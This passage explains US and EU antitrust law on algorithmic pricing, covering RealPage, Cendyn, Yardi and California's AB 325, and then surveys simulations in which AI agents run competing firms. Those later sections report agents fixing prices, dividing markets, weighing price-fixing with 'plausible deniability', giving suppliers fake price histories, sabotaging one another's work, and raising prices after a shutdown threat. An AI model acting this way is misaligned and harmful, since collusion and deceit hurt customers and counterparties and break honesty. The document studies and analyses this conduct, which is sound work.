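No court has tested the evidence on rents in a full trial of these claims. The student renters' lawyers used a regression, which tries to separate the software's effect from other influences. They estimated that the software had raised rents by an average of 10.9%, but they looked at only four cities and one month. The other renters pointed out that rents and use of the software had both increased between 2015 and 2023, but many other things affected rents in that period.

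According to ProPublica, prosecutors cited a landlord who told RealPage that it had started raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. Without a comparison with similar buildings, this example does not show how much of the increase the software caused. RealPage's lawyer said that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

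A working paper by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim gives some support to both sides. They combined records of which managers used pricing software with data on rents and occupancy. Managers who used the software raised rents faster than others when demand was strong but also cut them more when it was weak, as a landlord with better forecasts might do.

Calder-Wang and Kim then modelled the rents that landlords would charge if each considered only its own profits. Actual rents fit better with a model in which users of the software also took each other's profits into account. The researchers estimated that this added about $25 a month to the rent of an apartment. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at about $70 a month for each apartment priced with such software.

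Both estimates depend on assumptions about landlords' costs and how readily tenants move. If the software was more common in buildings with unusually high costs or loyal tenants, ordinary pricing could look like coordination. The evidence that the software changed how landlords set rents is stronger than the evidence for any particular overcharge.

### Harrington's model of a software vendor

The economist Joseph Harrington, who proposed the ban on certain pricing algorithms discussed earlier, also modeled in 2022 what kind of software a vendor would choose to sell to competing firms. In the model, the software helps firms adjust their prices to changes in demand. Harrington found that it does not reduce competition overall, but it still leaves customers worse off and raises the industry's profits because prices respond more to demand.

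The earlier model of the two flour wholesalers, in which both charge $20 and earn $400 a week, illustrates the reason. Suppose a vendor offers software that would make its users charge $22. If both wholesalers used it, each would earn $600. But if only one used it, the other could charge $21 and earn $625, so it would rather benefit from its rival's high price than buy the software.

Software that forecasts demand is easier to sell. Suppose that when the two wholesalers charge the same price, each sells 120 sacks of flour in a strong week and 80 in a weak one. If they can't tell which is coming, both charge $20 a sack. With accurate forecasts, competition would lead them to charge $20.80 in strong weeks and $19.20 in weak ones. Each wholesaler's average weekly profit would rise from $400 to $416. The average of the two prices is still $20, but bakeries spend more because they buy most of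 their flour when it is expensive.

The vendor could still sell the $22 software if each wholesaler believed the other would use it only if both did. The choice would then be between $600 if both used it and $400 if neither did. Courts look for this kind of interdependence when deciding whether a hub-and-spoke conspiracy has a rim.

RealPage, unlike the vendor in Harrington's model, also had competitors' private data. Its efforts to discourage landlords from rejecting recommended rents would make sense if those rents were higher than individual landlords wanted to charge. But employees also ignore good advice out of habit, so a vendor with a genuine forecasting tool might want high acceptance rates too.

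### One agent with a shared memory

Suppose a vendor runs a single AI pricing agent for five competing flour wholesalers and lets it keep one set of notes. On Monday, while working for wholesaler A, the agent records that A will soon charge $22 and that two bakeries have accepted the increase. On Tuesday, it reads that note while choosing a price for wholesaler B.

If the vendor advertised that the agent learned from all its clients, a court could find a rim much as in Tennessee, because each wholesaler would have provided private data knowing that its competitors were doing the same. That knowledge would be much harder to show if the vendor had promised each client a separate memory and then secretly combined the memories. Under EU law, the dispute would probably be about what the wholesalers knew or could have foreseen, as in *VM Remonts*.

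The runtime rule in the RealPage decree would suit this agent well, although the decree does not apply to flour. The vendor could give each wholesaler a separate memory and prevent the agent from opening one client's notes while working for another. A monitor could test the separation by putting a false price in A's notes and checking whether B's price changed. The vendor would also have to keep clients' data out of any instructions common to several clients.

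The decree bans RealPage from giving landlords other owners' private data "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age". A similar rule for flour would stop the vendor from sharing A's data even if it replaced A's name with "a local competitor". It should also cover a summary such as "bakeries in the north will accept $22" if the agent worked it out from A's sales.

The training rules are harder to apply to this agent because they treat training a model and running it as separate stages, while the agent learns as it works. If its notes counted as training data, it could perhaps use other clients' information after 12 months, but if reading them counted as runtime operation, it could not use that information at all. The second interpretation seems better because the agent reads the notes to set a price, and the decree defines runtime as anything a pricing product does while it runs.

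A note's age may also be hard to determine, because the agent might combine last year's sales with yesterday's prices in a single saved paragraph. To apply an age limit, the vendor would have to record the source and date of every figure and date the paragraph by its newest one. The limit would also need to vary by market. Holt, Phibbs and colleagues conclude from the RealPage settlement that the government judges the age of data relative to the particular market. Twelve months is a sensible starting point for year-long leases, but not necessarily for flour that bakeries buy every week.

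Limits on location have a similar weakness. A company can remove the city from a table of leases before training a statistical model, but a language model might still identify the city from a note about a bakery next to the cathedral.

The rule on equal price limits is useful if the agent's settings include such limits, but an agent can resist price cuts even if no setting causes it to. A monitor could test for this by simulating equally large rises and falls in demand and comparing the agent's responses. The decree allows the monitor to read the code, but the monitor would also need the agent's instructions, notes and past decisions.

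If the vendor had combined the notes but not trained the model on them, it could fix the problem by deleting them and starting again with separate memories. If it had also trained the model on them, it would probably have to retrain the model or return to an earlier version. Even then, all five wholesalers would still get their prices from the same model.

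## Gibson v. Cendyn and rivals who use the same AI supplier without pooling data

A vendor that stops pooling its clients' data may still sell all of them the same software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, decided in August 2025, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for California, Nevada and other western states) held that competing Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. The court said its answer might change if the vendor had shared the hotels' confidential data. Another appeals court has since revived a similar case over the same software, in which hotel guests do allege pooling.

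### What the Las Vegas hotels bought

The hotels licensed three products from a company called Cendyn or from Rainmaker, which Cendyn bought in 2019:

- GuestRev recommended room prices at least once a day, using the hotel's own prices and occupancy.
- GroupRev recommended prices for group bookings.
- RevCaster collected competitors' public prices, which GuestRev could take into account.

A hotel could put GuestRev on "autopilot", which sent new prices straight to the hotel's booking system. The hotel did not have to accept the recommendations, although an employee needed special permission to override one. Cendyn advertised that its clients accepted 90% of them, but the court had no figure for these hotels. Caesars started using the software in 2004, Wynn in 2008, and the last of the group by 2014.

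The guests who sued claimed first that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices, and second that the separate licences had together raised prices even without such an agreement. The trial court dismissed both claims. It saw a "fatal defect" in the first claim because the guests had not plausibly alleged that confidential data passed from one hotel to another through the algorithm.

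On appeal, the guests abandoned that claim. In their complaint, they alleged that each hotel gave Cendyn private data, but not that Cendyn used one hotel's data to price another's rooms. The appeals court therefore assumed that the hotels had not agreed with each other or pooled their data.

### Why the licences did not restrain trade

Each licence was clearly an agreement, so the court asked whether it restrained competition for hotel rooms on the Strip. It first considered whether the licences gave the hotels less reason to compete. If several hotels hired the same market research firm and learned that guests like to sleep late after a night at the casino, they might all start charging for a late check-out, but each would still want to win the others' guests. If the hotels instead agreed to follow Cendyn's prices, each could charge more without fear that the others would undercut it.

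The court also found that the licences left the hotels able to compete. The licences required Cendyn to supply software and the hotels to pay for it, but did not fix room prices or stop anyone from using another product. The guests relied on a 1960 case about car dealers whose association circulated a price list that no dealer had to follow. The court replied that those dealers had agreed to use the list as a starting point, whereas the hotels had bought the software independently. Higher prices alone did not prove harm either, since a firm can decide on its own to charge more.

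The two flour wholesalers show how rivals can use the same program and still compete. Suppose both use software that looks up the other's public price, *r*, and recommends the most profitable price in response, 10 + *r*/2. If both start at $22, the software recommends $21 to each, then $20.50, then $20.25. The prices approach $20, which is what the wholesalers would have charged without the software.

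### Hovenkamp's criticism and the case for the ruling

Hovenkamp thinks the Ninth Circuit's approach "seems quite wrong". Section 1 does not specify who must make the agreement. If a software vendor gets each seller to commit to its recommended price, it can run a cartel even if the sellers never speak to each other. The vendor may run the cartel better than the sellers could, because software with enough data can estimate costs and how strongly demand responds to price, and calculate the most profitable price for the group. Hovenkamp points to the autopilot feature and to how often hotels accepted the recommendations.

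The Justice Department had supported the guests. Arnold & Porter (2025) describe the US agencies' view that firms can break the law by using a common algorithm even if it only sets starting prices and their final prices differ. The agencies also think competitors can join a conspiracy by signing up with a vendor that has invited them to act together. In a brief asking the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, the American Antitrust Institute objected that the ruling created a category of agreements not subject to the rule of reason.

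The best defence of the ruling is that the guests had dropped the claim these arguments needed. The vendor Hovenkamp describes obtains a commitment from each seller, but Cendyn's licence did not contain one, and a hotel that accepts nine recommendations in ten may do so because it finds them useful. The court also said in its footnotes that hotels could still be liable if they agreed with each other to follow optional recommendations. If a series of separate licences were enough for a lawsuit, a hotel's legal position would depend on what its rivals bought. Caesars' position, for example, could have changed when Wynn bought the software four years after Caesars did.

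The court's reasoning is less convincing than its result, because its examples involve suppliers who do not tell competing hotels what to charge for a room. It compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, and warned that the guests' rule would expose even a contract to paint the hotel's dining room to antitrust scrutiny. The court could have examined the licences under the rule of reason and found too little evidence of harm, without holding that they did not restrain trade in the market at all.

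### The Atlantic City casinos

*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused to review *Gibson* on 20 April 2026. On 29 July, the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey and neighbouring states, decided *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, about Cendyn's software in Atlantic City.

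Guests there alleged that the software processed each casino-hotel's current private prices and occupancy "along with" its competitors', and that every hotel knew this. The trial court had dismissed the case because it did not think the guests had alleged pooling. The Third Circuit found that they had, in several paragraphs of the complaint. It also thought the guests could not fairly be expected to explain how secret software worked before they had seen any evidence from Cendyn. If each hotel knew that the others were supplying data and following the prices, that knowledge could form the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

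The economics of casinos made the claim more plausible. Suppose a hotel can fill 900 rooms at $100 or 800 rooms at $120, and makes another $100 from gambling for each room it fills. Ignoring costs, the higher price earns more from rooms alone ($96,000 instead of $90,000), but the lower price earns more once gambling is included ($180,000 instead of $176,000). A casino-hotel therefore has an unusually strong reason to cut prices when rooms are empty. According to the complaint, the Atlantic City hotels' occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22%. The court could think of "no other explanation" than collusion for keeping prices high.

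That goes rather far, given that it rests on one side's allegations. The Hard Rock casino-hotel opened in 2018 and may have taken guests from the others, although new competition would normally push prices down. The guests also alleged that Cendyn allowed overrides only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", that it scored hotels on how often they used overrides, and that one of its executives had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

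The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group supporting the defendants, asked whether petrol stations would be colluding if they used Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The court answered that the guests had alleged much more than shared formulas. They claimed that the software combined the hotels' private data and returned it as prices that each hotel expected the others to charge.

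The court made no finding about how the software works. Goerlich and colleagues think the two rulings may conflict and could eventually interest the Supreme Court, but the Las Vegas guests had not alleged pooling and had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim. Because both cases concern the same products, evidence from New Jersey may show whether the Las Vegas guests missed something or the Atlantic City guests were mistaken. As of early December, there were no reports that the casinos had asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

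### What Yardi's source code showed

In *Mach v. Yardi Systems* (2025), a case in California's Alameda County Superior Court, the parties first examined whether Yardi's pricing software pooled landlords' data. Renters had accused landlords of a "give to get" deal, in which each gave Yardi private data in return for rent recommendations based on everyone's data. After Yardi handed over the software's source code, Judge Michael Markman found that the software could not use the rents one landlord entered to recommend rents to another, and he granted Yardi summary judgment. Inside Class Actions, a legal blog, describes the case as the first about algorithmic price fixing to reach a summary judgment ruling.

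Yardi did collect competitors' rents, but it did so by having agents phone landlords and pretend to be looking for an apartment. Markman called this "the exact opposite" of the alleged deal, because those landlords had not agreed to share anything. Users of the software typically chose three to five similar properties for comparison. One feature also used nationwide trends to predict how many of a landlord's apartments would be available in 30 days, which would reveal very little about a nearby building.

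The renters argued that software can be part of a price-fixing scheme without using competitors' data. That is right in principle, since landlords could agree to follow any formula. But the renters then needed other evidence of an agreement, and they had not tried to show an explicit one.

The Seattle case against Yardi, in which the judge applied the per se rule in 2024, is still at an earlier stage. Goodman, Naranjo and Holtz (2025), in *Algorithm Price-Fixing Ruling May Lower Antitrust Claims Bar*, find that decision in tension with those of other trial courts. In March 2026 the judge dismissed ten out-of-state property managers because the court had no jurisdiction over them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties* (2026). That month the renters were opposing Yardi's request for a ruling without a trial, according to Law360's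 *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*. There were no reports of a decision by early December.

| Case | Private data pooled? | Recommendations binding? | Test | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | Guests did not allege it | No, but overrides needed permission | None, as the court found no restraint | Hotels won; Supreme Court refused review |
| *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) | Guests allege it | No, but Cendyn allegedly discouraged overrides | Per se claim of price fixing | Guests can proceed |
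| *Mach v. Yardi* (California) | No, according to the source code | No | Per se rule under state law | Yardi won |
| *Duffy v. Yardi* (Seattle) | Renters allege it | No | Per se rule | Case continues against remaining defendants |

### California's AB 325 and New York's rent law

California made such cases easier to bring under its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, with an amendment, AB 325, that took effect on 1 January 2026. As the law firm Paul, Weiss explains, the amendment defines a common pricing algorithm as any method shared by at least two users that draws on competitors' data to recommend, set or affect prices or other commercial terms. The definition covers both public and private data, and "price" includes workers' pay.

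The law firm Pillsbury explains that AB 325 bans using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It separately bans coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's recommended price or terms for similar products. Using such an algorithm is therefore not illegal in itself. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) warns that the coercion rule leaves companies uncertain about what they may do.

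The amendment also lowers the standard for a complaint. A plaintiff must still plausibly allege a conspiracy, but does not have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. The lower standard applies to Cartwright Act claims generally, so it may matter more than the rules about algorithms.

Hovenkamp thinks the California law would have changed the result in *Gibson*. Its easier standard might have saved the guests' first claim from dismissal. The coercion rule would have helped them less, because the hotels could reject recommendations and the guests did not allege who decided which employees could do so. The override scores alleged in the Atlantic City case would be better evidence of coercion, though a court might still see them as mere encouragement.

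New York's law, passed in October 2025, covers only residential rents. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects data such as rents or vacancies from two or more landlords and analyses it. The law's literal wording could cover software that phones landlords for data, as Yardi's agents did.

### The petrol station lawsuit

The lawsuit over Californian petrol prices is an early test of AB 325. Stempel reports in *BP, Marathon, 7-Eleven, Walmart sued for allegedly using AI* that drivers sued BP, Circle K, 7-Eleven and other operators in federal court in Sacramento on 22 June 2026. The drivers say the operators coordinated prices through Kalibrate, a fuel-pricing system that uses data from competing stations. Hovenkamp notes that the software can reportedly send new prices straight to pumps and store signs.

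The drivers allege that the system gave stations access to confidential information, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*. Kalibrate denies this on its website. Topgir's *Lawsuit claims AI was used to manipulate prices* quotes Kalibrate as saying that retailers' systems have "no shared data or models and no interaction between competitors". There were no reports of a ruling by early December.

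If Kalibrate is right, a claim under federal law would look much like *Gibson*. Under AB 325, the drivers could still argue that the stations used a common pricing algorithm, because the prices on rivals' signs are competitor data too. They would also have to show an agreement or coercion. Kalibrate might reply that separate systems for each retailer are not a common algorithm. But the statute's definition refers to a common method and does not obviously require a common database.

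### How a common language model could align prices

Firms that build their own agents may also depend on the same supplier. In its July 2026 opinion, the French competition authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold more than 84% of the market for AI agents. Two flour wholesalers could write their own instructions, keep separate records and still rely on the same language model.

One way this could align their prices is by leading their agents to make the same mistake. In the flour model, a one-dollar difference in price moves 25 sacks a week to the cheaper seller. Suppose each agent has to estimate that number but knows everything else. The table shows where prices settle for different estimates.

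| Sacks each agent thinks a $1 gap would move | Prices | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 (correct) | $20.00 and $20.00 | $20 |
| 20 and about 33 | $20.33 and $19.67 | $20 |
| 20 and 20 | $21.00 and $21.00 | $21 |
| About 33 and 33 | $19.00 and $19.00 | $19 |

The agents' errors can cancel out if they differ, but not if both agents rely on a model that makes the same mistake. A shared error can lower prices as easily as raise them, but firms are more likely to keep using a model that raises them. Each wholesaler earns $500 a week at $21 and $300 at $19, compared with $400 without the error.

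A wholesaler that replaced the first faulty model with an accurate one would cut its price from $21 to $20.50 and at first earn $506. Once its rival's agent had responded and prices had settled, it would earn about $469, less than it earned with the faulty model. Nobody has agreed to anything in this example, and neither firm needs to know that its agent is wrong.

A common model could also make competitors easier to predict. Before cutting its price, wholesaler A could ask its agent how a rival would respond. If wholesaler B uses the same model with similar instructions, the answer may be a good forecast of what B's agent will do. If A expects B to match the cut within a minute, A has little reason to make it. This is close to Ezrachi and Stucke's predictable agent scenario, and would usually be lawful tacit collusion. The forecast would be less accurate if B's instructions, costs or past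 records differed much from A's. Experiments with identical and mixed models give some idea of how much such differences matter.

A supplier could also align prices on purpose, for instance by training a model to avoid price wars. That would resemble giving competing landlords the same "synthetic curve", which the RealPage decree forbids. A firm that knew about the training and chose the model because its rivals were using it would be much closer to a conspiracy than a firm that just wanted a capable model.

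### How a common model could carry data between customers

A language model doesn't normally learn from one customer's messages while it is answering another's. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, and the model then handles each customer's messages separately. If A's agent tells the model on Monday that A will soon charge $22, that doesn't change the answer B's agent gets on Tuesday.

Data can pass between rivals in two main ways. The supplier might train the next version of the model on its customers' messages, or several customers might share part of the system around the model, such as saved notes or a searchable database. Shared notes and databases are the greater risk for current prices because they can pass information on immediately. By the time a new version of the model came out, A's $22 price would probably be out of date. But the model might have learned that A always abandons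 a price rise after two weeks if nobody follows, which could stay useful for years.

A supplier's promise not to train on customer data addresses the first route, if kept. It does not cover a separate vendor that builds pricing agents on the model and keeps its own notes. Planting a false price, as in the earlier shared-memory example, could test both routes. But a negative result would not rule out the training route, because a model can learn a general pattern without repeating the planted price.

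A court would still need evidence that the customers knew about the sharing, as the Atlantic City hotels allegedly did. A wholesaler that relied on a promise that its data would be kept separate would be in a much weaker position if it later learned the promise was false and carried on as before.

### Why common use proves little

If four competing wholesalers each buy from one of the three largest suppliers, at least two must share a supplier. Even two wholesalers, choosing independently and in proportion to market shares, would pick the same supplier at least 23% of the time. The actual figure could be much higher if one supplier is far ahead or if its model is best at pricing. Shares of the whole market for agents may also differ from shares among agents that set prices.

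Many firms that have never spoken to each other choose the same model, and conspirators might too, so a plaintiff would need evidence that separates the two groups. Examples include emails in which competitors discussed which model to buy, a vendor's promise that all its clients would hold their prices, or penalties for overriding the model's recommendations. Under AB 325, two agents that run on the same language model and read competitors' websites might fit the definition of a common pricing algorithm, but the plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

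*Gibson* leaves open whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outside company binding control over its prices. The Las Vegas hotels kept control because they could reject Cendyn's recommendations. A wholesaler that writes its agent's instructions and can switch it off also keeps control, even if it rents the language model. But if five wholesalers hired the same vendor to run their pricing agents and gave up the right to intervene, one company would set all five wholesalers' prices, even if it kept their data separate. Hovenkamp would consider this an easy case. The wholesalers could reply that each had hired the vendor to compete on its behalf, and a court would probably ask whether the vendor's agents ever undercut one another.

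## Experiments in which AI agents run competing firms

Researchers have begun to put AI agents in charge of competing firms in simulated markets to test whether the agents undercut one another. When the agents can send messages, they often propose minimum prices to each other within a few rounds. Agents that can only see prices still often charge more than the competitive price, though it is less clear that they are colluding.

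### Auctions with a chat channel

The forum post *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each run by a language model. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit over eight rounds. In every round, buyers submitted bids and sellers submitted asking prices without seeing anyone else's. A matched pair traded at the midpoint of their prices, so a bid of $93 and an asking price of $70 produced a trade at $81.50.

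The agents could also send messages through a channel that the instructions compared to WhatsApp. Nobody told them to use it or suggested what to say. Sellers used it to propose minimum prices, warn each other against undercutting and take turns getting the best bid.

OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored games out of 10 for illegal conduct. Across thirteen models, the share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, both made by xAI. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since o3 was also one of the thirteen models, and the post does not measure how much the messages raised prices. The instructions may also have encouraged illegal conduct by describing each agent as purely an execution algorithm and risk checks as another system's job.

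In some games, sellers could message buyers but not each other. One seller run by Claude Opus 4 repeatedly arranged with a buyer to trade at $52, and o3 scored this 9 out of 10. But a price agreement between a buyer and a seller is usually an ordinary sale. These two may have broken the auction's rules, but they did not fix prices with a competitor. The post gives no overall scores for these games, so it does not show how much difference it made when sellers could message each other.

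In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) compared ten sessions in which sellers could message each other once a round with ten in which they could not. In each session, five buyers and five sellers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded metal over 30 rounds. Sellers valued each lot at $80 and buyers at $100, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price.

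| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| Sellers' total profit | $451 | $613 |

Sellers who could exchange messages asked for higher prices, and their asking prices moved closer together. But the margins of error for trade prices with and without messages overlap, and the sellers with messages earned less on average because buyers often refused to pay. Dividing each group's profit by the average margin per lot suggests, very roughly, that sellers with messages sold 43 lots and those without sold 79. Each missed trade wasted $20, the difference between what the metal was worth to the buyer and to the seller.

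In another version, the researchers added a message from a chief executive threatening to shut the agent down unless it kept its profit margins healthy. The average trade price rose to about $96. The chief executive did not mention rivals, so a real manager who sent the same message could truthfully deny asking for collusion. But a court applying *VM Remonts* might ask what the manager could have foreseen an agent doing under such pressure.

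Agents can also reach the same price through different conversations. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares two simulations of three sellers. In one, each seller announced its own price and said it wanted to stay competitive, and their prices rose to 15 by the tenth turn. In the other, the sellers proposed and agreed on 15 from the first turn and wrote about avoiding price wars.

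Agents sometimes discuss the legal risk. Neves and Bussmann (2026) simulated markets with two sellers, in English and in Portuguese. According to the journal Stanford Computational Antitrust, communication amplified the agents' behaviour, including their expressions of concern about collusion.

### Anthropic's pricing game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar comparison. Three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to coordinate "who covers which niches", which sounds like a proposal to divide the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

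After the researchers removed every direct channel between the agents, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny using a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because four sellers who offer the same product and compete hard should also end up at the same price, close to the wholesale cost. The experiment shows how quickly agents with a private channel can agree. It does not show how much customers would have paid in either version, because Anthropic does not report the price levels or the number of runs.

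Anthropic also observed sabotage in a separate experiment that did not involve prices. It told three copies of the same model to convert one program into three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. The copies assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them, disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work. Newer models often settled these conflicts peacefully, and 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

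Other results in the same post are relevant to competing firms that use the same model. Copies of one model often made the same choice without consulting each other. For example, 18 of 30 agents working on a game gave a branch of their code the same name. But similar agents do not always cooperate. In a repeated game where everyone does well by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the others, the agents all betrayed each other at the same moment and their rewards collapsed.

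### Vending machines on the same street

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, has simulated vending machine businesses in which agents do more than choose prices. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated machine for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In an arena version, competing models run machines at the same location and can email each other. In an early arena game, Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with its rivals, and the price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism.

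Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on five arena games among Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of twelve runs and Opus 4.8 in four of twelve. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

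Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, and a larger share of its emails were about coordination. In one game, it wrote in its reasoning that price fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that it could describe as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

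In July, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The agents wrote to each other under human names, and knew the others were AI models but not which ones. Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that when all three could buy drinks for $1.50 a bottle, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then charged $2.14.

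Sol, which had a 65-cent margin on water, cut its price by one cent, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report the matter to head office. When Opus cut its price to $2.14, Sol complained to "management", an address the agents could write to for help, and demanded a penalty for Opus. Management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it.

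The latest arena study, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), found no collusion in four games between the three models, although all of them deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, gave suppliers fake price histories. Newer models may be less willing to collude, but four games with a different set of competitors are not enough to show that. Andon Labs' earlier *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than previous Claude models did, but Fable 5 then reversed the trend.

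### High prices without messages

A 2024 study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer is the usual starting point for experiments in which agents cannot message each other. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit, showed them recent results and let them keep short notes on their plans and what they had learned. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and nobody had mentioned coordination. Their notes often expressed concern about price wars. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went.

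Those two agents used the same model and had the same goal. Real competitors differ more, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests which differences matter. The agents ran mainly on DeepSeek-R1 and could not message each other. Each saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers told "patient" agents to consider profits over a long period and "short-sighted" ones to consider only immediate profits.

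| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| One language model, one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the earlier calculation about cheating, in which collusion depends on how patient the sellers are and how soon they notice a price cut. A short-sighted agent gives little weight to losses from a future price war, and an agent that cannot see its rival's past prices has trouble telling whether the rival has cheated.

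Keppo and colleagues see the effect of unequal data as support for the theory behind the RealPage case. But a firm that loses access to data does not always compete harder, as the Australian petrol example showed. Differences between agents do not always help customers either. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger model led on price, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed almost as high as with two identical patient agents.

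### Four firms and four models

Lee tested mixtures of models from different suppliers. In each run, four firms set prices for 200 rounds without exchanging messages. The firms used the cheapest current versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each supplier allowed. Lee ran each of eleven combinations 20 times and measured the last 50 rounds of each run.

Each firm's costs were 1.00 per unit. Competing firms would charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per round, while firms in a perfect cartel would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. Lee measured how much of that difference in profit the firms captured, so an average profit of 0.14 would count as 50%. A negative figure means the firms earned less than they would have by competing.

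| Firms in the market | Average price | Share of possible cartel gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

On average, markets in which firms used different models were not significantly less collusive than markets in which they all used the same one. Mixed markets with Gemini tended to be more collusive than the single-model results would suggest, and those with Claude tended to be less so, except when the two were together. The evidence for any particular mixture is weak after allowing for the number of comparisons Lee made.

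The GPT markets show why a high price is poor evidence of collusion. Prices there were higher than a cartel would have charged, and the firms lost so many sales that they earned less than competing firms would. The agents' notes contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever firm had changed its price last. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices similarly stuck at 3.00, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative outcome while earning less than half of what they would have earned under competition.

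Lee also found that the firm that kept prices up did not earn the most. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini started with the highest price and stopped cutting while its price was still the highest. Its rivals settled a few cents lower and took some of its customers. An investigator who assumed that the most profitable firm led a suspected cartel could therefore pick the wrong one.

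### Whether anyone enforces the cartel

In the usual theory of collusion, firms keep prices high because rivals will punish a price cut. In Lee's experiment, a firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and leave each rival with 0.08. Yet after the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini firms that saw a rival undercut them lowered their own prices in the next round only about one time in five.

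*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests whether an agent responds when a competitor cuts its price. Suppose two agents both charge 1.81. Tran and Yu copy the whole market and force one agent in the copy to charge 1.63 for one round. If the other agent then charges 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full. Both versions use the same random draws, so the forced cut should account for nearly all of any difference between them.

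Even firms that are competing normally respond to a rival's price cut. In the flour model, a wholesaler earns the most by matching half of the cut. In Tran and Yu's market, a firm that cares only about current profit would match 29 to 44% of it. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it is stronger than that and the cheating is unprofitable.

By this standard, only one of nine language models that set prices without special training, GPT-5.2, punished its rival. It matched the rival's price cuts almost exactly, although only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Simpler programs that learned prices by trial and error punished more severely, cutting their own prices by 1.3 times as much as the cheating rival had.

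The researchers also multiplied every amount of money by ten. This should multiply prices by ten and change nothing else, whether firms are competing or colluding. But a small Qwen model from Alibaba priced far above the monopoly price before the change and almost exactly at the new monopoly price after it. The model was probably relying on familiar-looking numbers. In a separate test, it barely reacted to its rival, but the second set of prices alone might have been mistaken for evidence of a perfect cartel.

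Training can produce agents that charge the same prices for different reasons. Tran and Yu trained some small models against a rival that copied their last price, and others against a rival that kept undercutting them. In the main examples, each kind captured about 96% of the possible cartel gain when paired with a copy of itself. The first kind ignored price cuts, so undercutting it would have been profitable. The second kind matched cuts, which made large ones unprofitable, but models learned to do this in only four of nine training runs.

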